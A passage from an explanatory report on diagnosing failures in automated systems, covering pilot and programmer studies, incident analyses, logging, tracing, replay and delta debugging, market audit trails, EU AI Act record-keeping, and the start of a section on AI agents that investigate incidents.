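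Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments and found a similar trade-off. More automation improved performance while everything worked but worsened it after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the method supports this conclusion. The method ranks the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and compares that order with the order of the results. This comparison can show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a company can't use it to judge whether the everyday benefit outweighs the worse performance after a failure.

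People need time to resume even a familiar task. In a paper on automated driving, Schwarz cites evidence that drivers may need about 15 seconds to regain control of a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to steady it completely. These drivers already know how to drive and can see the road. The Iberian grid's operators would have had to diagnose an unfamiliar failure in the 27 seconds between the first large trip and the grid's collapse.

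### Airline pilots and failed instruments

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had sixteen airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with various automatic systems switched off. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average.

The pilots still read the instruments and handled the controls fairly well, although only two ever practised without any automatic help. They did worse at keeping track of where they were and what to do next. When they navigated without the flight computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error.

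The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots. A copilot working with the researchers carried out instructions but offered no advice.

| Failure | Pilots who remarked on a problem | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who got into difficulty | Pilots who diagnosed the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned altitude | 13 |
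| The pilot's heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but fewer worked out what it was, and many did so too late. With the faulty altimeter, 12 pilots left their altitude and 13 diagnosed the problem, so at least nine did both. Those pilots probably diagnosed it after leaving their altitude, since the faulty reading led them off course. The cockpit had another altimeter that was correct, and all five pilots who failed to check it left their altitude.

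During the airspeed failure, no cockpit instrument gave a correct speed. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who had reported more mind-wandering during the session also set off more stall warnings. With only 16 pilots, this doesn't show that mind-wandering caused the extra warnings, and less able pilots might both mind-wander more and diagnose worse.

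Casner and colleagues can't show that automation caused the weaknesses, because they had no comparison group of pilots who had flown for years without automation and had not tested these pilots earlier in their careers. However, an experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues in 1971 found the same pattern in trained pilots who had stopped flying for four months. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that diagnostic skill fades sooner than manual skill, but weaker evidence that automation is the cause.

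### Tools that point to the fault

If people lose diagnostic skill, a tool might make up for some of the loss. *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) evaluated Tarantula, a tool that ranks a program's lines by how suspicious they are. It runs the program on many tests and records which lines each test uses. If f is the share of failing tests that use a line and p is the share of passing tests that use it, the line's score is f / (f + p). A line used in every failing test and one in eight passing tests scores 0.89, while a line used in every test scores 0.5.

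In the main experiment, 24 graduate students each looked for two faults, with up to 30 minutes for each. One fault made square blocks in Tetris rise when a player rotated them. The other, which was harder, was in a program that reads data files. Half the students had the tool for the first fault and the other half had it for the second.

The students with the tool were slightly faster on average at both tasks, but chance could explain the differences. Among the ten strongest students, those with the tool found the Tetris fault in about nine minutes and those without it took over fourteen, a statistically significant difference. But Parnin and Orso identified the strongest students by whether they had completed both tasks, which the tool might have affected.

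Ten students clicked on the faulty line when the tool showed it to them, but only one then stopped searching with the tool. The others went on for another ten minutes on average. They had found the fault but didn't yet understand how it caused the failure, so a list of suspicious lines can leave most of the diagnosis undone.

The tool may still have helped students fix the original fault instead of working around it. Several students without it made the blocks behave correctly by changing how the game rotated them, which left the fault in place. None of the students who used the tool to fix the fault did this.

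Parnin and Orso contrast these results with an earlier experiment on Whyline, a tool that lets a programmer ask why a program did something and shows the code responsible. Twenty people investigated two real faults in a program of about 150,000 lines, and those with Whyline finished twice as fast. The two experiments suggest that helping programmers trace how a failure happened may be more useful than giving them a list of places to look, but they used different people and faults, so they don't prove that one tool is better.

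A tool that supplies the whole diagnosis can have drawbacks. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) in which 30 maritime students dealt with problems on a simulated ship. Some used a system that diagnosed the problem automatically, while others used one that gave the same advice but made them enter readings from the affected parts of the ship first. The students with the automatic system took more wrong actions. When the researchers removed both systems, the students who had entered readings approached new problems more methodically than the others.

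### Learning to debug with an AI assistant

The pilots had learned to diagnose instrument failures before they came to rely on automation, but programmers who start out with AI assistance may never acquire the equivalent skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers as they first learned Trio, a code library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half had access to an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

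The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin report as 17 per cent. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some participants spent a long time composing questions. But everyone in that group finished the second task in time, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

The gap was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. This explanation is reasonable, though they had not planned to compare question types.

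People in the AI group also used the assistant in different ways. The four who repeatedly asked it to find or check for errors averaged 24 per cent and were the slowest. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 per cent. The two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86 per cent.

These groups are very small, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who wanted to learn may have asked better questions and studied harder. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of the differences between the groups.

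Larger experiments have found conflicting overall effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved people's performance at the time but harmed their later performance without it. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. But in a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to AI raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained the most.

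In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who practised logic puzzles with cheap AI help available also improved less than people without AI. Their reward rate rose by 1.32, compared with 1.95, but the statistical evidence for a difference was weak.

Whether AI assistance harms learning seems to depend on whether people still do the reasoning. None of this shows how an engineer's skill changes over several years. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the tasks, and their assistant used GPT-4o, which is much less capable than the AI agents programmers use now. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because programmers using them spend less time working out what to ask.

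### Engineers in real incidents

Unlike participants in an experiment, engineers in a real incident can't assume there is a fault anyone can find. Researchers who study real incidents are limited to those that people recorded and agreed to share.

Courtney Nash runs the VOID, a public collection of more than 10,000 reports of software incidents. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (2024), she searched the VOID for terms such as "automation" and "load balancing", found 459 reports and narrowed them to 189. She then classified what automation had done in each incident, for example whether it had contributed to the problem or got in the way of fixing it. People had to intervene to resolve 75 per cent of the 189 incidents.

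The figure shows that people still do essential work in many of the incidents that companies choose to publish. Automation may handle more than a quarter of the problems it encounters, because probably nobody publishes an incident report when a backup server takes over smoothly. People may also have diagnosed fewer than 142 failures, because an intervention can be as simple as a restart.

In *Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response*, Grayson traced engineers' theories through the chat logs of four incidents at internet companies and supplemented the logs with interviews.

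In one of these incidents, a website became slow and many of its internal services had trouble connecting. Half an hour in, some engineers blamed memcache, a system that keeps frequently used data in memory, while others suspected the network. A network engineer who could see more of the traffic ruled out memcache and found that the connection between two data centres was full. About an hour in, somebody remembered that the company had changed its backups earlier that week to travel over that connection. The change had caused no trouble until the weekly backup began.

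In another incident, a small share of requests disappeared without reaching any server. Engineers suspected a recent rule that sent some traffic to test machines, but removing the machines did not help. A network engineer then found an old rule that was sending requests to a machine that no longer existed. The new rule had somehow reactivated the old one. Removing both rules stopped the errors, but the engineers never agreed on why the two rules interacted.

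Grayson found that engineers gave priority to recent changes even when the evidence may have favoured another explanation. In the case of the missing requests, this habit was helpful but not sufficient. The new rule triggered the failure, but the failure also required the old rule, which nobody would have found by looking only at what had changed that day.

The SNAFUcatchers workshop included a similar partial success. A service that tests new software stopped working, and restarting it helped only briefly. The engineers came to suspect a message server run by an outside supplier, but the supplier said it was working properly. They moved to a new copy of the server anyway, and the service recovered. The supplier never gave them information to confirm the diagnosis.

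In every case presented at the workshop, engineers were surprised by how their own system worked. They relied heavily on basic commands and raw logs, even though their companies had sophisticated monitoring tools. The companies chose which cases to present, and in each one engineers had contained the problem before it became a full outage, so the workshop is good evidence of how skilled teams succeed but not of how often they do.

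Automation can also hide the evidence that people need. Suppose a faulty altimeter makes an aircraft's automatic throttle cut power during a landing. The autopilot raises the nose to keep the aircraft on its path, so the path looks normal while the speed falls. By the time the pilots notice, the aircraft may be close to stalling. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automatic control could camouflage a failure in this way until it was too late to correct.

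Woods (2025), in *Risks Out-of-Control When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, describes a re-examination of 18 aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues. They found that automated systems could conceal the misbehaviour of other automated systems and, by compensating for it, put the aircraft into an unusual state from which recovery was harder. Pilots sometimes had ambiguous clues or too many alerts, and the automation could speed up events just when they needed time to think. Something went wrong on all of these flights, so the re-examination can't show how often the same compensation keeps a flight safe.

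All the field researchers also face *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. Memcache was producing errors when the engineers suspected it, and they couldn't see the network traffic that ruled it out. Their theory looks careless once a reader knows that backups had filled the connection. Hindsight also makes Knight's 97 unread emails look like obvious warnings.

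Chat logs reduce this bias because they record what people believed before they knew the answer. Some bias remains because engineers type only some of what they think, and the researcher who selects the relevant messages already knows how the incident ended. In an experiment, researchers can decide what counts as a correct diagnosis before anyone starts looking.

### Why expertise misleads on new failures

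The psychologist Gary Klein's idea of recognition-primed decision making helps explain how experts can be both fast and wrong. Experts often recognise a situation as one of a familiar kind instead of comparing possible explanations. This brings to mind a likely cause and an action that has worked before. SNAFUcatchers saw signs of this in engineers who began by looking quickly across the whole system for clues, before they had a theory to test.

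Recognition works well if the same symptoms usually have the same cause and people learn afterwards whether they were right. It fails when a new cause produces familiar symptoms. Cloudflare's engineers had recently dealt with large attacks, so a network that kept failing and recovering looked like another attack. A beginner might not have made the same mistake, but would also have been slower to recognise a real attack.

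Automating the response to familiar failures makes this problem worse. Suppose a service has 100 failures a year, 90 familiar and 10 new. An engineer who always begins with the familiar explanation is right 90 per cent of the time. The company then automates the response to 85 of the familiar failures, using scripts or AI agents. The engineer now sees only 15 failures, 10 of them new, and by following the same habit is right only a third of the time.

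The engineer's skill has not changed yet, but the engineer now has 85 fewer failures a year to practise on. The company may still be better off, because machines handle those 85 failures. But its engineers' record before the change is not a reliable guide to how well they will handle the failures that remain.

More practice on familiar faults is unlikely to fix this. In the 747 simulator, pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may be rehearsing only a few well-known failures. Bainbridge had recommended teaching general strategies instead. Trainers can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of, but they can choose one the trainee has never seen and make the trainee reason from the instrument readings.

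It also helps to bring in people who know different parts of the system. In both incidents that Grayson describes in detail, a network engineer who had access to information that the first responders lacked made the breakthrough. A company that relies on such people needs to keep them available and make it easy to call them early, as NATS failed to do with its software supplier.

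## Recording, replay and audit tools

Recording tools can let more people see what Grayson's network engineers saw, including after the failure is over. The tools save events at machine speed, so people can go through them later at their own pace.

### Logs and clocks

The simplest record is a log, a list of events with the time of each. If a program logs every millisecond of a one-second failure, an engineer can spend a week studying that second. When the events come from several machines, the engineer merges the machines' logs by time, which works only if their clocks differ by less than the time between events.

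Most computers set their clocks by exchanging messages with a time server. Suppose a shop's computer sends a request when its clock reads 0 milliseconds. The server's clock reads 108 when the request arrives and 109 when the reply leaves, and the shop's clock reads 17 when the reply gets back. The exchange took 17 milliseconds and the server held the request for 1 of them, so the messages spent 16 milliseconds travelling. If each direction took 8, the server's clock read 108 when the shop's read 8, so the shop's clock is 100 milliseconds slow.

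The calculation assumes that the messages took equally long in both directions. If one message took nearly all of the 16 milliseconds, the correction would be wrong by almost 8 milliseconds. Firms that need much better accuracy use satellite receivers and network hardware that timestamps each message as it passes. Others can at least log the possible error beside each recorded time, so that an investigator knows which events are too close together to put in order.

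### Following one request through three services

Even with perfect clocks, the merged logs of a busy website are hard to read because thousands of requests overlap. Distributed tracing groups events by request. The first service to receive a request gives it an identifier, and every service passes that identifier along with any call it makes. Each service also records the start and end times of its piece of the work, called a span, and which span triggered it.

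Suppose a customer buys coffee online. The checkout service queries the stock service for availability, and the stock service queries the warehouse service. All the spans carry the identifier 4821.

| Span | Service | Called by | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Checkout | Customer | 0 ms | 1,180 ms |
| B | Stock | A | 20 ms | 1,160 ms |
| C | Warehouse, first attempt | B | 40 ms | 1,040 ms, no answer |
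| D | Warehouse, second attempt | B | 1,050 ms | 1,140 ms |

An engineer reading the checkout's log would learn only that the stock service was slow. The trace shows that the stock service worked for about 50 milliseconds and spent the rest of its time waiting for the warehouse. Its first request timed out after one second, and the retry got an answer in 90 milliseconds.

Each retry has its own span, so an engineer can count the first attempts during a retry storm and see that the number of customers has not grown. The engineer can also use the "called by" column to order many events without accurate clocks, as in Lamport's method.

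Tracing slows the system down. In *Dapper* (2010), a paper on the tracing system they had built at Google, Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues reported that tracing every request to a web search service made the average response about 16 per cent slower, while tracing one in 1,024 had no measurable effect. But a sample that small usually misses rare failures. If a fault affects five requests a day, the chance that the sample includes any of them that day is about half a per cent. Some companies therefore collect trace data for every request, hold it briefly, and keep only the traces of requests that were slow or failed. This saves storage, but the services still have to produce all the data.

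A shared identifier would probably have helped NATS, whose engineers thought AMS-UK was sending nothing to FPRSA-R. They would have seen the same identifier arrive before every shutdown. Tracing would have helped less when weekly backups filled the connection between two data centres. The traces would have shown slow calls across that connection but not the backups, because no customer's request had started them.

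### Flight recorders

An airliner's flight data recorder holds at least the last 25 hours of readings and overwrites the oldest. Programmers use the same design, which they call a ring buffer. A program that logs 1,000 events a second at 200 bytes each would produce about 17 gigabytes a day, but its last ten minutes fit in 120 megabytes. Engineers can therefore record much more detail in a ring buffer than in a permanent log, and they save the contents only when something goes wrong.

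Someone or something has to stop a looping recorder before it overwrites the events investigators need. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder held two hours of sound and kept running after the landing, so it recorded over the accident. Congress has since required recorders that hold 25 hours.

The trigger of a metastable failure is especially easy to lose this way. If a three-second freeze starts a retry storm and an engineer saves a ten-minute buffer fifteen minutes later, the buffer contains only the storm. A better design saves the buffer automatically at the first sign of trouble, such as when the queue passes a set length. The recorder also needs to survive the failure. In the Iberian blackout, missing recordings left some generator trips unexplained.

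### Running a failure again

An engineer with a log or a trace can study only what somebody chose to record. Deterministic record and replay avoids much of this limitation by recreating a program's whole run, so the engineer can ask new questions afterwards.

It relies on the fact that a program repeats itself exactly if it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs at the same points. The recorder doesn't need to save the program's calculations, because the replay will redo them. It does need to save:

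- the version of the program and the contents of its memory at the start
- everything that came from outside, such as messages, file contents, clock readings and random numbers
- the exact point at which each interruption arrived
- the order in which parts of the program running at the same time used shared memory

The last item makes a race condition repeatable. In the earlier example, a sale of three bags and a delivery of 200 both started from a stock record of 99, and the record sometimes ended at 96. Once a recorder has captured one such run, every replay ends at 96. The engineer can stop the replay anywhere without disturbing the timing, because it follows the recorded order regardless of which process is faster. Some tools can also run the program backwards, so the engineer can look up when the stock record last changed and return to the moment when the sale overwrote the delivery's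 update with 96.

Recording every use of shared memory slows a program down a lot. The debugger rr, which began at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, avoids this recording by letting only one part of the program run at a time. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record and Replay for Deployability*, measured the slowdown on five tasks. Four took between about 1.5 and 1.8 times as long as usual. The fifth, a software build that normally uses many processor cores, took almost eight times as long. An engineer hunting a bug can accept these delays, but a stock exchange can't run at half speed just to have a recording if it crashes. Running one part at a time also changes the timing, so some races may never occur while the recorder is on.

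The storage needed for a recording depends mostly on how much input the system receives. A server that receives 10 megabytes a second needs 864 gigabytes a day for its inputs before compression, and a thousand such servers need 864 terabytes. Engineers can reduce this by saving a full copy of the memory every few minutes and discarding inputs received before the last few copies were made. The inputs include customers' passwords and card numbers, so the recording needs as much protection as the live system.

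A replay can show how a failure happened, but an engineer who changes the program can't always keep using the recording. If the engineer adds the missing check to the coffee program and replays the morning, the repaired program sends one order, but the recording contains the warehouse's replies to thirty. Once the program departs from the recording, the engineer has to simulate the warehouse. This is easy if the warehouse runs a small program, but simulating a stock market is harder because the missing replies would be other traders' decisions.

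### Delta debugging

Once people can repeat a failure, they can search for its causes by changing one thing at a time. This is slow when there are many possible causes and misleading when the failure needs several of them together. The computer scientist Andreas Zeller automated the search with a method he called delta debugging. In *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?* (1999), he applied it to a new version of the debugger GDB, which had 178,000 changed lines, and found the one change that caused a failure within a few hours.

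Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt published the best-known form of the algorithm in 2002. It starts with a set of changes that together cause the failure and a test that shows whether the failure occurs.

1. Divide the changes into two groups.
2. Test each group alone. If one causes the failure, keep only that group and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, leave out one group at a time and test the rest. If the rest still causes the failure, discard the group left out and return to step 2 with the remaining groups.
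4. If neither step helps, divide each group in half and return to step 2.
5. Stop when every group is a single change and the failure needs all of them.

Suppose programmers have made eight changes to the coffee system since it last worked. Change 3 makes the program check the stock every minute instead of every hour. Change 6 makes the warehouse send its confirmations in a batch every half hour instead of immediately. Nobody knows yet that these two changes, each harmless alone, together cause repeat orders.

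| Test | Changes applied | Repeat orders? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1–4; 5–8 | No | Divide into four pairs |
| 3–6 | 1, 2; 3, 4; 5, 6; 7, 8 | No | Leave out one pair at a time |
| 7 | 3–8 | Yes | Discard 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | No | Keep 5 and 6 for now |
| 9 | 3–6 | Yes | Discard 7 and 8 |
| 10–13 | 3; 4; 5; 6 | No | Leave out one change at a time |
| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | No | Keep 3 |
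| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | Yes | Discard 4 |
| 16 | 3, 6 | Yes | Stop, since neither works alone |

The search tests sixteen of the 256 possible combinations, not counting repeats. If the engineer could be sure that adding a change never hides the failure, eight of the sixteen tests would be unnecessary. Tests 3 to 6, for example, only repeat parts of tests 1 and 2. The algorithm still runs all sixteen because one change can hide another's effect.

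Delta debugging also works on inputs. In 2002, Zeller and Hildebrandt took an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser and automatically reduced it to the one line responsible.

Each change in the resulting set is necessary, given the others. The set therefore satisfies the but-for test, although the engineer still has to work out why changes 3 and 6 clash. There may be other such sets. If changes 3 and 6 could each cause repeat orders alone, the algorithm would find one and discard the other, so the engineer should fix the one it found and test everything again.

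The method also needs a test that gives the same result every time. If the failure appears in only half of the runs that should produce it, the engineer has to run each combination seven times to bring the chance of missing it below one per cent. The method cannot be used on the Flash Crash, because nobody can run a test of it.

### Fault injection

All of these tools depend on records that people decided to keep before the failure. Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break part of a system and watch what happens, can show before a real failure whether they are keeping the right ones. Netflix made the practice famous around 2011 with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours.

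Netflix mainly wanted to know whether its service would survive. To test diagnosis, someone has to break a component without telling the responders which one, then see whether they can identify it from their ordinary records. Suppose a tester tosses a coin twenty times, each time to choose which of the coffee automaton's two faults to cause, the crashed receiving program or the broken return link. An engineer with only the shop's log will get about ten right, no better than guessing. An engineer who also has the scanner at the loading bay should get all twenty.

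Diagnosing twenty faults out of twenty is encouraging but not conclusive, because an engineer who could diagnose only 86 per cent of such faults would still get all twenty right about one time in twenty.

The twin plant method gives a complete answer to the same question by analysis, but only for a model of the system. Fault injection tests the real system, including parts that a modeller would leave out. In one of the SNAFUcatchers cases, stopping Apache on purpose would have revealed that the monitoring tools depended on it.

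Testers can't inject a fault that nobody has imagined, but they can often imagine the failure it would cause. Nobody at NATS could have been expected to think of a flight plan with two places called DVL, but testers could have made a test copy of FPRSA-R shut down on an arbitrary plan and asked the engineers to name the plan from the log, which would have shown that they couldn't.

Deliberately injecting faults is risky because they can spread through a tightly coupled system just as real ones do. Engineers limit this risk by testing on a copy of the system first, then breaking a small part of the live system with a control ready to undo the change. Engineers who run a power grid or an air traffic network may have to test only on a copy.

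### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Each company in a market can choose its own recording tools, but usually only a regulator can make them all keep compatible records. The largest attempt is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders for American shares and options. The SEC proposed it on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the Flash Crash. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC proposes uniform 'audit trail'*, the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said regulators would get in real time most of the data needed to reconstruct such an event, and the rest within days.

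The SEC's investigators had waited much longer for data on the crash. The SEC reported in the Federal Register (2012) that its staff first tried to rebuild the order books for thousands of shares from existing audit trails, but could not remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in sequence. They then combined data from four exchanges, with more than 5.3 billion records. The work took nearly five months and covered an estimated 90 per cent of the day's activity.

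The CFTC had finished a detailed analysis of the E-mini's order book by early July, within about two months. Analyzing one contract is a much smaller job than analyzing thousands of securities, so the comparison does not show how much time the scattered records added. But the duplicate records and the uncertainty about their sequence that the SEC's staff described came from combining sources that nobody had designed to be combined.

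The CAT resembles distributed tracing, except that it joins the records afterwards. A broker reports an order under its own identifier and reports again when it sends the order on, and the exchange reports what it received. The database links these reports under one number, so a regulator can follow an order from the customer's broker to the trade or cancellation.

In 2012 the SEC adopted a rule requiring the Consolidated Audit Trail, and in 2016 it approved the exchanges' plan to build the system. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019 and told the SEC in July 2024 that the system was complete.

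The cost also grew. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) compares the 2016 estimate of about $55.8 million a year with an initial budget of more than $248 million for 2025. Much of the increase came from higher market activity. The plan had allowed for 58 billion records a day, or 14.6 trillion a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Annual volume was more than ten times the estimate and the budget was between four and five times, so each record cost less than planned.

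FINRA (2026), which supervises American brokers, attributes much of the consolidated audit trail's cost and complexity to design choices in the SEC's rule. FINRA has an interest in that explanation because its subsidiary runs the audit trail's database. It still considers a consolidated audit trail essential.

The exchanges' approved budget for 2026 was lower, at about $156 million. In March 2026 the SEC allowed further savings, including deleting data more than three years old, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). A three-year limit should rarely hamper an investigation of a crash that everyone noticed, but it could matter when suspicion arises late. The authorities charged Sarao, for example, almost five years after the Flash Crash.

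The privacy dispute is partly about what the CAT is for. Under the original plan, the database would have held names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers, which help regulators catch manipulators who use several brokers. The American Securities Association, an industry group, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (quoted in Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The SEC dropped the most sensitive items in 2020 and further personal details in 2025. In January 2026 it ended the collection of customer information and allowed the exchanges to delete what they already held.

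Regulators need much less than that to reconstruct a crash. The CAT still gives each customer a code that lets regulators follow one trader across several brokers, and they can ask a broker for the name if they need it. Removing the names slows an investigator somewhat but does not affect the recorded sequence of events.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT from the exchanges and pay for it with money from Congress. Randall reports that the plan aims to cut costs by more than $100 million a year, and that firms would keep reporting substantially the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, so the CAT continues under the existing arrangement for now.

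Even a perfect Consolidated Audit Trail would not record all the trading in another Flash Crash. It covers shares and options, but the sale that regulators blamed for the 2010 crash was of futures, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees. Investigators would still have to combine two sets of records whose timestamps might not match.

### How closely traders' clocks must agree

The European Union set much stricter limits on clock error than the SEC has proposed. Under the technical standard that took effect with its MiFID II trading rules in January 2018, a firm using high-frequency trading programs had to keep its clocks within 100 microseconds (0.1 milliseconds) of international standard time. The limit was one millisecond for most other automated trading and one second for trading by voice.

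The SEC's November proposal would require most of a firm's clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, and those used only for manual orders to be within one second. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), firms would also have to check their clocks before the market opens and during the day, and keep records of the checks for at least three years.

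During the Flash Crash, high-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 E-mini contracts in 14 seconds, or about 1,900 a second. Two clocks that are each within 50 milliseconds of the true time can disagree by up to 100 milliseconds, in which these firms traded about 190 contracts on average. The European limit allows a disagreement of at most 0.2 milliseconds, in which they traded less than half a contract on average.

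An exchange can already sequence the orders in its own book, since they all pass through one system. The clock limit matters when investigators compare records across firms or exchanges, for example to find out whether a firm withdrew its orders before or after a price fell elsewhere. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, they often won't be able to tell which happened first.

### Logging and incident reporting under the EU AI Act

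The EU AI Act extends record-keeping duties to AI, mainly to "high-risk" systems such as those used to select job applicants, assess credit or help run critical infrastructure. These systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their life. The supplier and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

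These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment published in July postponed them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), refers to delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would use to comply.

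The logging duty requires systems to record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It sets no limit on clock error. Unless the technical standards are more exact, two companies could both comply and still keep logs that nobody could merge.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act separately requires suppliers to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A supplier must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

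Those limits are far shorter than most of the investigations described earlier. The Act therefore lets a supplier send an incomplete report first and a full one later. A likely connection is enough to require a report, so the supplier can't wait for a diagnosis.

Article 73 also protects evidence. While investigating, a supplier must tell the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This is useful because repairs and restarts often destroy the state that investigators need. The supplier can make the change once it has told the authorities, so the rule need not delay an urgent repair for long.

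The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. It appears to start on 2 August 2026, the general starting date under Article 113 as amended, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the sections that define those systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a template for the reports, so companies can prepare.

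Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, under a chapter of the EU AI Act that has applied since August 2025. The scope of this duty is uncertain. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026.

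### What an auditor can check before a failure

A law that requires records does not ensure that anyone can use them. Before a failure occurs, an independent auditor can test whether the records are usable, starting with whether they contain enough information. The auditor lists pairs of faults that would need different responses and checks whether the two faults in each pair would leave different records. Simple questions can also expose gaps, and "Which message did this program receive last?" would have been a good one to ask at NATS.

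To test the clocks, the auditor sends one signal to every machine at the same moment and compares the times they log. If the times differ by 40 milliseconds, investigators can't trust the logged order of events less than 40 milliseconds apart. Clocks drift, so the auditor also needs the history of clock corrections, which the SEC's proposal would require firms to keep.

The most demanding check is a drill in which people reconstruct a past failure. The auditor picks a failure whose mechanism is known and gives the stored records to engineers who did not work on it. The engineers have a fixed time to put the events in order and explain them. The auditor compares their account with the established one and notes what information they had to ask for. The result means little if the engineers have read the original report, so an unpublicised failure or a secretly injected one is better.

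A drill would also show whether investigators could get the records. On an ordinary day, an auditor could ask each supplier for the kind of files that outsiders lacked after the November air traffic failure, and time the response. The auditor should be independent, because a company that audits its own records may be too lenient.

There is little direct evidence that audits like these improve diagnosis. The case for them rests mainly on failures where the gap was simple enough that someone could have found it in advance. An audit also covers only the faults on the auditor's list and the system as it was that day. If engineers change the software the next week, they may remove the log entry that the result depended on.

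### The price of recording more

Recording everything to avoid missing records can contribute to a failure, as the tool that logged every command did in one of the SNAFUcatchers incidents. Engineers can design a recorder to discard entries when it falls behind, so that the main system never waits. The log then has gaps when the system is busiest, which is often during the failure. The recorder should at least count what it discards, because an investigator might otherwise mistake a gap for a period of low activity.

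Recording everything also produces more than people can read. The CAT took in about 600 billion events per trading day in 2024, and regulators have to search it with programs, some of which may now be AI systems. People can miss much smaller records too, as Knight's staff did when they overlooked 97 emails.

Recording only a few events is cheaper and exposes less private data, but somebody has to predict which events will matter. A sensible compromise is to keep a small permanent log and a detailed flight recorder, with strict limits on who can open the recorder. The recorder discards most of its detail within minutes unless a failure makes it worth keeping.

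As with the Flash Crash, more detail about what happened may not reveal the cause. A trading firm's program may withdraw from the market because of the price, late data or an order deep in the book, and the order record would look the same in each case. If the program also logged which of its rules had made it withdraw, investigators could tell these reasons apart, but they still wouldn't know what the rest of the market would have done if the firm had stayed.

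## AI systems that diagnose failures

Monitoring tools record far more data than people can read during a failure. AI agents read much faster, and some companies now have them search logs and traces for the cause during an incident. How much time this saves depends on how often the agents are right and how quickly an engineer can tell whether an answer is right.

### How an agent investigates

A language model can't inspect a system by itself. It works inside a *harness*, a program that feeds it data and carries out its requests, such as a search of the logs. Suppose the coffee program has started ordering every minute. An agent might go through these steps:

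1. It establishes which shops are affected and when the trouble began.
2. It forms rival hypotheses: customers are buying more coffee, the warehouse's receiving program has crashed, or confirmations are arriving late.
3. It works out what each hypothesis predicts. A rush of customers would show up in the sales records, and a crash would mean that no coffee had left the warehouse.
4. It queries the records, often several at once, and discards the hypotheses that don't fit. Here sales are normal and coffee has gone out.
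5. It compares the times of orders and confirmations and finds a half-hour delay.
6. It reports the delay, the records that support this explanation and its reasons for rejecting the others.

An engineer would do much the same, but one query at a time.

### Diviner at Meta

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta uses to investigate incidents in the systems that rank and recommend content. The agent has investigated several thousand so far.

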